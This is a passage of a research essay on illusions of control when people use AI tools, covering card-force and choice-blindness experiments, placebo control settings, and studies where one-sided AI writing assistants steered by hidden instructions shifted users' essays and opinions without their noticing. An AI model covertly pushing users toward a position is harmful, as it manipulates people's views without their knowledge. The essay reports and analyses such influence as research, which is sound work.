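3. The magician lays the bottom part of the deck crosswise on the part he lifted off.
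4. She asks his name, then lifts the upper pile and tells him to take "his" card. It is the card that was on top from the start.

The spectator gets the same card wherever he cuts the deck. If the magician stacks the two piles the other way round, the spectator gets the card he really cut to. The comparison is neat because the spectator does the same thing both times but influences which card he gets only in the second.

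Pailhès and Kuhn tried both versions on 60 people in a university café and asked them, before they looked at the card, to rate how much control they felt over it from 0 to 100. The average was 46.8 and did not differ between the two versions, though the evidence for no difference was only moderate (the data were 3.8 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one). Of the 30 people who received the forced card, two realised that the cut hadn't mattered.

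The middling ratings don't suggest that people felt firmly in control. Many later said they gave a low rating because they had to take a particular card or couldn't see its face, and the researchers doubt that their scale was ideal. The ratings are less informative than what people failed to notice.

The 91 magicians surveyed by Pailhès and Kuhn rated the pause and the distraction in step 4 as the most important parts of the trick. A second experiment with 90 people showed that the trick works just as well without them. In a third, the researchers numbered the backs of the cards, so that anyone could see that the forced card was the original top card. Only five of 30 people saw through the trick. Even when the experimenter left out the cross and just pointed at the original top card after the cut, 14 of 30 saw through it. The rest typically said they had expected to get the card they cut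 to and assumed they had.

Pailhès and Kuhn suggest that people replaced an unfamiliar sequence of events with a familiar one, in which cutting the deck decides the card. People who use AI tools could make a similar mistake. Requests usually affect answers, so a user has little reason to check whether a particular phrase in her request made a difference.

### Sliders that don't work

Software can also have controls that don't do what they're supposed to. *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) studied settings that supposedly let people adjust their social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when there was a setting, whether or not it worked. When the feed wasn't what they expected, they often held themselves responsible.

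The placebo effect of control settings may be much smaller than it first seemed. In the 2018 study, a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, analysed data from 762 American adults who had browsed a Twitter feed for a minute in spring 2023. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a placebo slider that showed a random part of the feed, some had a button that swapped the first two threads, and some had no setting at all. The largest difference between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users also found a small effect.

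Hsu and colleagues measured felt control separately from satisfaction. They estimated that using the placebo slider raised the probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Using the working slider had, if anything, a smaller effect. Both estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no effect. Only about three in ten people with a slider used it, and they may have differed from the rest to begin with.

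The placebo slider changed which posts appeared, so a user who moved it and saw new posts was right to think that she had changed the feed. But she had only the illusion of control over how popular those posts were.

### Expecting help from an AI that isn't there

In another group of experiments, people believed that an AI was helping them when it did nothing. Hsu and colleagues review several of these. Players who heard that an AI was adapting a game to them felt more immersed, though there was no such AI. People solving anagrams thought they did better when they believed that an AI was adjusting the difficulty, even if the experimenters had described the AI as unreliable. *The Illusion of Performance* (2024) mentions a related finding by Kosch and colleagues that an interface falsely presented as supporting people lowered measures of their workload.

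People who expected help from an imaginary AI judged the experience as if they had received it, as patients do with a placebo. They were wrong about the AI's influence, not their own. Someone who credits the AI with her success at anagrams may even underestimate her own part in it. She would have an illusion of control only if she thought that something she did, such as choosing a setting, made the AI more helpful.

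This matters for research on AI tools because both mistakes can make people rate a tool highly. Users of a writing assistant may think it improved their text because it did, or because they expected it to. Neither reason implies that they think they steered the assistant.

### Crediting the wording

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a funny opening line for a wedding speech. The first result isn't funny, so she keeps rewording the request. The fifth result is good. She decides that the fifth wording was the reason, and saves it for next time.

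She could easily be wrong. If every attempt has a 30% chance of pleasing her, whatever the wording, the chance that at least one of five will please her is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. She stops as soon as she gets a line she likes, so all the earlier wordings will have failed. If she succeeds on the fifth attempt and calculates ΔP with the final wording as the action, she gets 1/1 − 0/4, or 1, the highest possible value, even though the true ΔP is zero.

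If wordings do differ, one success is only weak evidence for the wording that produced it. Suppose that half of the wordings she might try succeed 20% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. A wording that succeeded on its only try is twice as likely to be from the better half as from the worse half, so its expected success rate is 33%, compared with 29% for a wording that failed on its only try. She would be right to prefer the fifth wording, but the wording probably doesn't explain why the fifth line was funny and the first one flat.

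She did influence the outcome by persisting. If wording makes no difference, trying up to five times instead of once raised her chance of getting a good line from 30% to 83%. She would be right to credit her patience or her ear for a good joke, and any illusion would be in crediting her wording.

Prompting has two features that encourage the illusion of control in laboratory experiments. A capable tool often succeeds, and the user writes a prompt every time. But to show that a particular user has the illusion, a researcher would need to compare how much the user thinks the wording mattered with how much it did.

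For the first part, the researcher could ask her how many good lines she would expect if the chatbot answered the first wording 100 times, and how many for the fifth. The researcher needs both answers because a high number for the fifth alone could just mean she is optimistic about the chatbot.

For the second part, the researcher would send both wordings to the same model many times, from the same point in the conversation, and have her rate the results without knowing which wording produced them. If the gap she predicted is clearly larger than the gap in her ratings, she has an illusion of control over the quality of the line.

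A handful of repeats isn't enough to show which of two wordings works better. If each succeeds about 30% of the time, the standard error of the difference between their measured success rates is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n), where n is the number of results per wording. The standard error measures how far that difference typically strays by luck. With 20 results each, it is about 14 percentage points, so luck could easily hide a real advantage or create a false one. With 200 each, it is under 5 points. A user who tries each wording once can learn very little about which works better, however carefully she pays attention.

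## Choice blindness and the defence of altered choices

The spectators in the card trick had no reason to want one face-down card over another, but people can also fail to notice when an option they do prefer is replaced with a different one. This failure is called choice blindness. In experiments, people say which option they prefer, the experimenter secretly hands them a different one, and many then explain why they chose the one they were handed.

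People who work with AI tools often approve text that the tool has changed since they last read it. They may treat their approval, and the reasons they can give for it, as proof that the text is what they wanted. These experiments test how reliably approval and reasons show what a person wanted.

### Swapped faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, introduced the procedure with a card trick of their own:

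1. The experimenter shows the participant photographs of two women, and she points to the face she finds more attractive.
2. He lays the photographs face down and slides one over to her. On some trials, he uses a concealed second card to give her the face she turned down.
3. She picks up the photograph and explains why she chose it.
4. At the end of the session, he asks whether she noticed anything odd, and then reveals the trick.

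Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs of faces, three of which involved a swap. Excluding two people who saw how the trick worked, participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Even those given unlimited time and dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of swaps.

The count depends partly on how hard researchers look for detections. Johansson and colleagues counted any sign at the time that something had gone wrong. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions, and anyone who claimed to have noticed a swap could pick out the suspicious photographs. Together, these methods brought the total to at most 26%. The first general question alone added only one detection to those made at the time.

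Before revealing the trick, the researchers described it as a hypothetical experiment to people who had shown no suspicion. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% thought they would notice the swaps in such an experiment.

The explanations for swapped faces were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces people had really chosen. Some were clearly confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons that cannot have been the real ones. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, such as praise for the woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Many were too vague to tell which face they described.

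### Reversed moral opinions

People may not care much which of two strangers' faces they prefer. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime.

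Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions of the same statements. For example, "forbidden" had become "permitted", while the participant's rating stayed where it was. The experimenter then had participants read out two of the reversed statements, restated the position ("so you do agree that...?") and asked them to explain it.

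Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as corrected if the participant reacted to it at the time or later said that something had felt wrong. By this measure, participants corrected 44.4% of the reversed principles and 50.0% of the reversed issues. Even so, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Those who objected almost never suspected a trick. They assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

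Independent raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. They all agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. These participants had gone beyond letting an error pass and produced new arguments for a position they had rejected minutes earlier.

### What people prefer afterwards

Accepting a swap can affect later preferences. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people given the option they rejected, as if they had chosen it, have shown a stronger preference for it within seconds. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites experiments in which swapping faces influenced people's later choices between faces, and secretly reversing their answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

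If a user's preferences can change in this way, asking her again later won't reliably uncover a swap, because she may have come to like the altered version.

### Choosing between AI answers

Wu's own experiment applied the procedure to text written by AI. Fifty people recruited through the paid research site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and selected the better one in each pair. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed them a single answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to write down their reason. In four of those ten cases, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

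The 50 participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of them missed all four of their swaps. A swap counted as detected only if the participant's written reason explicitly said that this was not the answer they had selected, so criticising the answer was not enough.

The confidence interval is a little too narrow because it treats the 200 trials as independent, although each person contributed four and all 18 detections came from only 11 people. Correcting for this would widen the interval by roughly a quarter to a half, so the rate of missed swaps would still be very high.

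Wu sorted the undetected cases into three kinds, according to which answer the written reason fitted.

| Kind of justification | What the person wrote | Number | Share of all swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Reasons that fit the answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| **Recall** | Reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| **Generic** | Praise that could fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |
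| **Detected** | An objection that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |

In one case where a participant accepted a swapped answer, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant had chosen an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

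Such cases are memorable but make up only about a fifth of the total. Among the 111 undetected cases where the reason clearly fitted one answer, 62% fitted the answer the person had really chosen. These people missed the swap but were still defending their own choice. Some may have barely read the new page and written down what they remembered.

Language models sorted the cases. Wu checked the first round by hand, and other models then reviewed the accepted cases, which led to 13 changes. Explicit objections are easy to recognise, but matching a vague sentence to one of two similar answers is harder, so the split between the three kinds is less certain than the 91% figure.

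### From silence to lack of control

It is tempting to conclude from these results that people don't control what they endorse. Spelled out for one of Wu's participants, the argument would run as follows:

1. She preferred answer A to answer B.
2. The page presented B as her choice, and she did not object.
3. Since she did not object, she did not notice the swap.
4. Since she did not notice and gave reasons, she endorsed B.
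5. She would have endorsed whichever answer the page presented as hers.
6. Therefore, her choice does not control what she endorses.

The conclusion is too strong even if all the premises are true. In ordinary software, the page shows the answer the user picked. If she endorses whatever it shows, she endorses A after picking A and B after picking B, so her choice determines which answer she endorses. Even in a swap trial, her choice determines what she sees, because the page shows the answer she didn't pick.

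Her approval would then be a poor check, because it probably won't reveal a change made to the answer between her choice and her approval. This conclusion is narrower, but it matters for AI tools because a tool that revises a draft can change things the user had already decided.

The three kinds of justification count against premises 4 and 5. Someone who writes about A while looking at B hasn't clearly endorsed B, and someone who writes "Good response" may not have endorsed anything in particular. The other premises have problems too.

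### Noticing without saying so

Premise 3 rests on the assumption that people who don't mention a swap haven't noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a screen. Eight of the 30 trials involved a swap. Participants looked at the resulting picture for five seconds before explaining their choice, while a camera measured their pupils, which tend to widen with surprise.

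Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps during the experiment. After learning about the trick, they looked through all the pairs and identified 84.5% of the swaps, with few false alarms. Ten participants had reported none, but later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants who had reported only some swaps often said they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

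When the researchers asked if anything had been special about the experiment, 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed selections before anyone had told them about the swaps. This suggests that they had noticed at the time, although people can sometimes work out only afterwards that a picture was wrong. Their pupils also widened more for swapped pictures than for unswapped ones, even in trials where they said nothing. The pupil measurements are weaker evidence of conscious noticing, because the typists described earlier slowed down after their own errors but still took the blame for the computer's.

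Grassi and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the general validity of choice blindness. They make a strong case that researchers can't assume people missed a swap just because they didn't report it. But their experiment made swaps easier to notice than Johansson and colleagues' original did. It had eight swaps instead of three, and people reported more of them as it went on. Only ten of the 41 participants reported the first swap, although 31 picked it out later. Johansson and colleagues also let people sort through the photographs only if they said they had noticed something, whereas Grassi and colleagues asked everyone to do so.

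In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven objected to at least one, though even they missed more than half of their swaps (26 of 44). Another nine never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. The other 60% gave no sign of awareness, though Wu had no measure like pupil size that might have revealed more.

If a person notices that her choice was altered but doesn't object, we should judge her self-knowledge differently than if she had been fooled, but the altered choice stands in both cases. As Wu points out, a participant who silently notices the wrong answer leaves the same record as one who is fooled. Similarly, if someone suspects that an AI tool has changed her argument but assumes she misremembers and sends the text anyway, the changed argument still goes out.

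### Politeness and trust

People might notice that their choice was altered but keep quiet to avoid embarrassing the experimenter. This is a more serious worry for the face and moral opinion experiments, where the experimenter was nearby, than for Wu's, which took place online. Wu argues that politeness can't explain the effect and cites *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024). That study compared 16 autistic and 21 non-autistic adults because autistic people may be less susceptible to social pressure from experimenters. A comparison of such small groups could easily miss a moderate difference.

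Online participants could have had other reasons to go along with what the page showed. Wu recruited only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on the site, and some may not have wanted to risk that rate by complaining. The page also required a written reason of a minimum length, so people who were unsure still had to write something.

Trust seems to me a better explanation than politeness. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) gave participants hints about how competent the experimenter was. Participants were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Wu's page stated which answer the participant had selected, and websites are usually right about what someone has just clicked.

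It can be reasonable to trust such a page over a hazy memory, just as the typists reasonably assumed they had typed what was on the screen. But reasonable trust doesn't make the participants' approval a better check for alterations. Users who trust an AI tool to preserve their meaning will be the least likely to notice when it changes what they meant.

### Weak preferences

If someone barely prefers A to B, a swap doesn't override much of a choice, and premise 1 is true only in a weak sense. One of Grassi's participants described a choice between similar pictures as a "50:50 decision". Wu's participants may often have felt the same way, since their choices matched the existing preference labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

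Strength of preference affects how often people notice a swap. Hall and colleagues found that people were more likely to catch a reversal at the time if their original rating was further from the middle of the scale. Grassi's participants reported more swaps when they were more confident in their choice. But weak preferences can't explain all the missed reversals, because participants in the moral survey still missed 31.4% of those involving ratings at the ends of the scale. An extreme rating isn't necessarily a deeply held conviction, but people who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals.

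Detection also depends on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the same 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% of swaps between sad ones. Because detection rates vary this much, Wu's 91% is a poor guide to how often people would miss changes in an essay or a program.

### Nothing to compare it with

Wu's participants saw both answers while choosing but only one while explaining their choice. To catch a swap, they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, and the page didn't show whether the displayed answer had been the first or the second. Wu acknowledges that professional rating platforms often keep both answers on screen.

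A side-by-side view would probably expose many more swaps, though Wu didn't test one. This limits how far the 91% applies and suggests that the failure is partly due to the tool's design. A chatbot that returns a whole rewritten document puts its user in much the same position as Wu's participants, while a coding tool that marks every changed line does not, at least if the programmer looks at the marks.

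### When the words are one's own

Wu's participants judged chatbots' answers to other people's questions. They had no stake in either answer and had probably never seen the text before. A writer may remember her own argument much better because she worked it out herself. But she may also read her own text less carefully because she thinks she knows what it says.

A limited search found no experiment in which an AI tool secretly changed the meaning of people's own writing and they then defended the result. It found none for code either, though it included no separate search for code. Logan and Crump's program secretly altered what people typed, but those people were copying single words.

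Experiments on eyewitnesses come closer. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered a questionnaire about it. The researchers changed some of the answers by sleight of hand, discussed the altered answers with the participants, and then gave them a second questionnaire to see whether their accounts of the film had changed. The participants had given the original answers themselves, but to somebody else's questions, and no AI was involved.

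*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied people's own opinions. In summer 2025, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Then-current AI models produced another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their view, but did so only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI-assisted version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted thought those paragraphs expressed more extreme opinions, an effect most writers said they didn't want.

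This isn't choice blindness, because the writers knew that an AI had written the paragraph. About half of those who preferred it said that it reflected their opinion better than their own attempt. They could be right, since a first attempt may understate what a person thinks.

An experiment to fill the gap could ask people to write a short statement about something that matters to them. A tool would correct the spelling throughout and, in a few randomly chosen sentences, also change the claim. For example, it might turn a proposal to close the high street at weekends into one to close it every day. The writers would then read the statement as their own corrected text and explain several altered and unaltered sentences. They would do the same with someone else's statement, which they had chosen as the best of several. Comparing the two would show whether having written the words protects against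 choice blindness.

Half of the writers would see the tool's changes marked, and the other half would see a clean copy. A separate group would know from the start that the tool might change claims and would earn money for each change they caught. Their results would show how many changes people can catch when they are looking for them and have no reason to keep quiet about them.

Before revealing the changes, the researchers would ask writers whether any sentence had seemed wrong. They would then show both versions of each altered sentence and ask which one the writer had written. If writers who don't know guess, they will be right half the time. The share who know is then 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the share of correct answers for changes that writers had let pass. For example, if 70% of answers were correct, 40% of writers would know which version was theirs. Some of them might have recognised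 it only when they saw both versions together, so the first question would still be needed to estimate how many had noticed the change earlier and kept quiet.

In a version for programmers, researchers could change how a function each participant had written handles an empty list, then ask the participant to explain what the function does. Some participants should be allowed to run the code, because programmers can often catch by testing a change they missed when reading. In either version, the researchers would need to point out every change at the end and return the original work, because accepting a swap can change what people later believe their own views are.

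## Being able to reject a suggestion and still being influenced by it

Wu's participants didn't know that anyone had swapped their choices, whereas people who write with an AI tool usually know which words are suggestions and can reject any of them. Users often mention this ability when they explain why they felt in control, but it doesn't let them decide which points the tool proposes or leaves out.

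### "I kept only what I agreed with"

Set out in steps, the user's reasoning is:

1. I could have refused every suggestion.
2. I kept only what I agreed with.
3. So the text reflects what I would have said.

People can reject suggestions, agree with everything they keep, and still be influenced, because they agree with far more than they would think to say. Suppose the high street writer agrees with ten points about the closure, five for it and five against. On her own, she would have thought of two from each side. An AI tool offers her six points, all in favour. She rejects one as silly and keeps the other five. She agrees with every sentence of the resulting essay, but it is one-sided, and it would have been balanced if she had written it without the tool.

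If she writes by accepting suggestions, her text consists of the points the tool offers that she agrees with. Rejecting suggestions keeps out points she disagrees with, but it doesn't bring the text closer to what she would have written unaided. In the example, she agrees with five of the tool's points but would have made only two of them unaided.

Premise 2 is often doubtful too. A user may accept a sentence she has only skimmed, or one she merely doesn't disagree with. The suggestions may also change her mind, so that she ends up agreeing with a point she would have disputed at the start.

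### Watching the session again

In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from the US and UK wrote their opinions of social media's effect on society. When a writer paused for about two seconds, an assistant built on GPT-3, a model several generations old, suggested a continuation. The researchers designed the suggestions to favour social media for some participants and criticise it for others.

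Straight afterwards, each participant spent 30 to 45 minutes watching a replay of the session with an interviewer. The replay showed the text growing, the cursor moving and the suggestions appearing. The interviewer paused it at moments such as when the participant accepted or rejected a suggestion, and asked what they had been thinking.

Many writers described planning a sentence, seeing a suggestion and switching to reading it. They then asked themselves whether they agreed with it, often applying a low standard. One accepted sentences because they didn't contradict what he was going to say. Two said that after a few sentences they had started pressing the tab key to accept suggestions without reading them in full. People often reworded what they had accepted or added an example from their own lives, but they usually kept the main idea.

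Participants were confident that they were in control because they could refuse a suggestion or change it later. One denied any influence "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another saw that he had moved away from his neutral starting position, but he didn't mind because he could have taken it back. A third had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggested criticisms about fake news, mental health and harassment. After watching the replay, this participant defended the suggestions, saying they "weren't wrong".

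Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. Two participants who disagreed with their assistant wrote counterarguments to its points, so its suggestions still helped to set their subject. A trained writer avoided this influence more effectively by typing so fast that no suggestion had time to appear, which gave the writer some control over M as well as over what to keep from it.

Nineteen interviews can show how people reason but not how common that reasoning is. The participants also explained their thoughts after the fact, and some who said the assistant had changed their direction may have been wrong about what they would have done without it.

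### Topics in the logs

For a larger sample, Bhat and colleagues used the logs of an earlier experiment. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports that experiment, in which 1,506 Americans wrote about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without AI, and the rest had a GPT-3 assistant that favoured one side. After removing incomplete and unusual records, Bhat and colleagues had 1,291 sessions, 829 of them with AI.

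Writers with an assistant took an average of about 31% of their text from it. The median writer accepted 28 words in an essay of 112, or 25%. Most of the words were therefore the writers' own, but the content of the essays suggests that the assistant still influenced them.

The researchers used language models to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as "Addiction and distraction". They then estimated how closely the essays' topics followed those of the suggestions, both for the whole essay and for only the words that writers had typed themselves.

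| | Whole essay | Words the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rise in a topic's share of the text for each extra percentage point of suggestions** | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| **Variation in topic shares that suggestions account for (R²)** | 85% | 51% |
| **Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it** | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| **Odds of covering a topic after seeing a suggestion about it, compared with seeing none** | 3.97 times | 1.65 times |

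If 20% of writers would cover a topic without seeing a suggestion about it, multiplying the odds by 3.97 raises that share to about 50%. If 20% would also type something about the topic themselves, that share would rise to about 29%. The suggestions predicted the topics of writers' own sentences, which should not have happened if writers had only added the tool's sentences to an essay they were going to write anyway.

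The correlation may have another explanation, though. The assistant continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone already writing about loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

The original experiment partly addresses this worry because it assigned people to groups at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote without AI, while those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. Because of the random assignment, writers' own interests can't explain the difference between the groups. But that comparison covers whole essays, and the evidence that suggestions changed what people typed themselves depends more on the correlations and interviews.

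### Opinions that moved without people noticing

Jakesch and colleagues made their assistant one-sided by putting a hidden instruction at the start of the text. In early tests, this failed when a writer argued strongly for the other side, because the suggestions then took the writer's side. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Writers could still reject any suggestion, but they had much less influence, though still some, over what the assistant suggested next. Its suggestions took the intended side 86% of the time when it wrote a full sentence, but only 62% of the time when it finished a sentence the writer had begun.

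The odds that a sentence argued for social media were about twice as high with the favourable assistant as in the control group, which wrote alone. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant had similar effects on both writing and opinion in the other direction. Both shifts in opinion were small (0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations).

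Few participants thought that this had happened to them. Among those whose own view matched the assistant's, 34% said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those whose view didn't match. Only 10% of the first group and 30% of the second disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable".

These answers show less than they seem to. A rise from 35% to 45% could come from one person in ten changing their answer, so many of those who denied any influence on their opinion may have been right. The question about balance covered two things at once, and a suggestion can be reasonable while belonging to a one-sided set. Jakesch and colleagues also measured people's earlier opinions only by asking them afterwards to recall what they used to think.

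Later experiments dealt with some of these problems. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in all. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education. On a five-point scale, those who received one-sided suggestions from GPT-3.5 ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than people who wrote alone. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing, as a third group did, had a weaker effect.

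The second experiment used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers had measured opinions weeks in advance. People who used the assistant shifted towards the views it suggested, while the control group's opinions didn't change. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

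Roughly 30% of the assistant's users in the first experiment accepted none of its suggested words. Dolan writes that the shift in attitudes occurred even among them. If so, this would be the clearest case of people being influenced by suggestions they rejected. But Williams-Ceci's wording is that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which may mean only that the average still shifted when they were counted. People who reject every suggestion may also differ from other users to begin with.

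Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 experiments, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that people's attitudes shifted even when the team told them about the bias before or after they wrote.

### Preferring the AI's version of one's own opinion

All of these assistants had hidden instructions to take a side, and they ran on models that are now old. Röttger and colleagues, who had British writers compare their own paragraphs with AI versions, used newer models and didn't steer them towards any position. Those writers could also reject the AI version unusually easily, because they had already finished their own paragraphs and could simply keep them.

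The writers still preferred the AI version in 2,835 of 4,503 cases (63.0%) and their own in 708 (15.7%), with no preference in the rest. When the researchers compared the ratings that 10,017 readers gave the paragraphs, they left out the cases where writers preferred their own version, because those writers would not have sent the AI version.

On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative than the writers' own, 9.6 points more optimistic, 9.5 points clearer, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. The opinions in them were also 4.5 points more extreme. The AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem better educated, richer and more likely to be native speakers of English.

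The paragraphs also became more alike. Writers who had sounded unsure in their own words gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had sounded confident gained fewer than three.

Writers were more willing to seem clearer than to seem more extreme, rating their acceptance at an average of 81 out of 100 for the first and 35 for the second. The changes were smaller when the AI received more input, but they did not disappear. Across the 20 scales, ratings moved by an average of 10.5 points when the AI received only a number for the writer's level of agreement, and by 4.8 points when it received a full paragraph to rewrite.

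In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a warning that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme. They didn't edit significantly more than the others or choose the AI version significantly less often. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of this tendency is unlikely to explain why writers accept the AI version. But a general warning doesn't tell a writer how AI has changed her own paragraph. She may believe the warning and still think her paragraph is an exception.

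Another follow-up suggests that writers were partly trading closeness to their own position for confidence and clarity. When a system picked AI paragraphs that stayed closer to the writer's position, the extra extremity fell by more than half. But those paragraphs also seemed less confident and less clear, and writers preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

### Good ideas from other people

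People get ideas from books and colleagues all the time, and nobody thinks they have lost control of their opinions. One participant in Bhat and colleagues' study said he wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. If he considered those points and decided they mattered, it is hard to see why leaving them out would have made the essay more his own. What people would have said unaided is not a more authoritative account of their views, since it depends on what they happened to remember at the time.

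This is a good reply to anyone who treats all influence as a loss of control. People who endorse a view after reflecting on it may well have enough control over what they stand behind. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study often preferred the AI version because they thought it expressed their opinion better, and people sometimes find that someone else has expressed their opinion best.

But the reply doesn't show that the text reflects what the user would have said. Someone who takes an argument from a book doesn't usually claim that she would have made it anyway. The reply also applies only to ideas that people have reflected on. The participants who pressed tab without reading the whole sentence hadn't reflected on it, and the experiments with swapped choices show that people can approve a text, and even give reasons for it, without having chosen it.

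Röttger and colleagues also found a reason not to rely entirely on the writers' endorsement. They compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers said about themselves on the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the readers' impressions less accurate. Writers can therefore feel that a paragraph expresses their opinion better even when it gives readers a less accurate idea of that opinion.

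The comparison with a colleague also depends on what the colleague leaves out. Each point he makes may be worth adopting, but if he mentions only one side, the person he advises may end up with a view she wouldn't hold if she had heard the rest. She can allow for this if she knows which side he favors, but most users of the opinionated assistants didn't see them as unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that good arguments explain the whole shift in opinion. Essays favored the assistant's position from the first sentence, whereas arguments should persuade people gradually, and most people weren't aware that they had changed their minds. Neither point settles the question, because one good argument can change a first sentence, and people forget where their reasons came from. Williams-Ceci's experiment provides better evidence, because a list of the same arguments had a weaker effect than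 the suggestions did. However, a suggestion that interrupts a writer mid-thought probably gets more attention than an item on a list.

### Telling endorsement from drift

A writer's opinion may change because she met a good argument or because she went along with whatever the tool suggested. If she then learns what the tool left out, the change should last in the first case and shrink in the second. The failure of the warnings doesn't show which happened, because people who ignored a warning would have given the same answers as people who thought about it and still found the arguments convincing.

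A better test would show writers the arguments the assistant left out. Researchers would measure support for a proposal, have people write about it with a one-sided assistant, and measure support again. They would then show people the strongest arguments from the other side and measure support a third time. Suppose average support rises from 50 out of 100 to 62 after writing, then falls to 53 once people have seen the opposing arguments. Nine points of the 12-point increase then depended on the assistant leaving those arguments out, and the other three may reflect a change the writers would endorse.

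They are only candidates, because people also stick to a position they have just defended in writing. A comparison group could read both sides' points at the start and write without the assistant. If this group also ends up at 53, the remaining three points are probably due to the arguments. Both groups will have seen the same arguments, so if the assistant's users stay at 62 while the comparison group is at 53, the difference must come from something else, such as the order in which they saw the arguments or the act of writing for one side.

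To test for influence on the text rather than on opinions, researchers could ask people to list the points they want to make before the assistant is switched on. After the session, they would show each writer which points she had dropped and which she had added, and let her revise the essay. If she keeps it as it is after seeing both lists, she has endorsed the changes, which pressing tab to accept a suggestion doesn't show. If she puts her own points back, she had lost track of them while writing. Science News reports that Naaman takes a similar precaution in his own work by writing down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

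## Taking credit for joint successes

How much credit people take for work done with an AI tool can depend on how it turned out. Self-serving attribution means claiming a larger part in successes than in failures when one's part in both was the same. Overclaiming means claiming a larger share of joint work than one contributed, whatever the outcome, and a person can do either without the other.

### Two errors in one answer

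Suppose a consultant writes reports with an AI tool and, according to records of her sessions, does 30% of the work on each one. She tells a colleague that she did 65% of the work on the reports clients liked and 45% on those they didn't. She overclaims by 35 percentage points after a success and by 15 after a failure. The self-serving effect is the difference, 20 points.

Here she is beside two other invented consultants, whose logged share is also always 30%. The averages assume as many successes as failures.

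| | Claim after success | Claim after failure | Average overclaim | Self-serving effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna (the consultant above)** | 65% | 45% | 25 points | 20 points |
| **Ben** | 55% | 55% | 25 points | 0 |
| **Carla** | 40% | 20% | 0 | 20 points |

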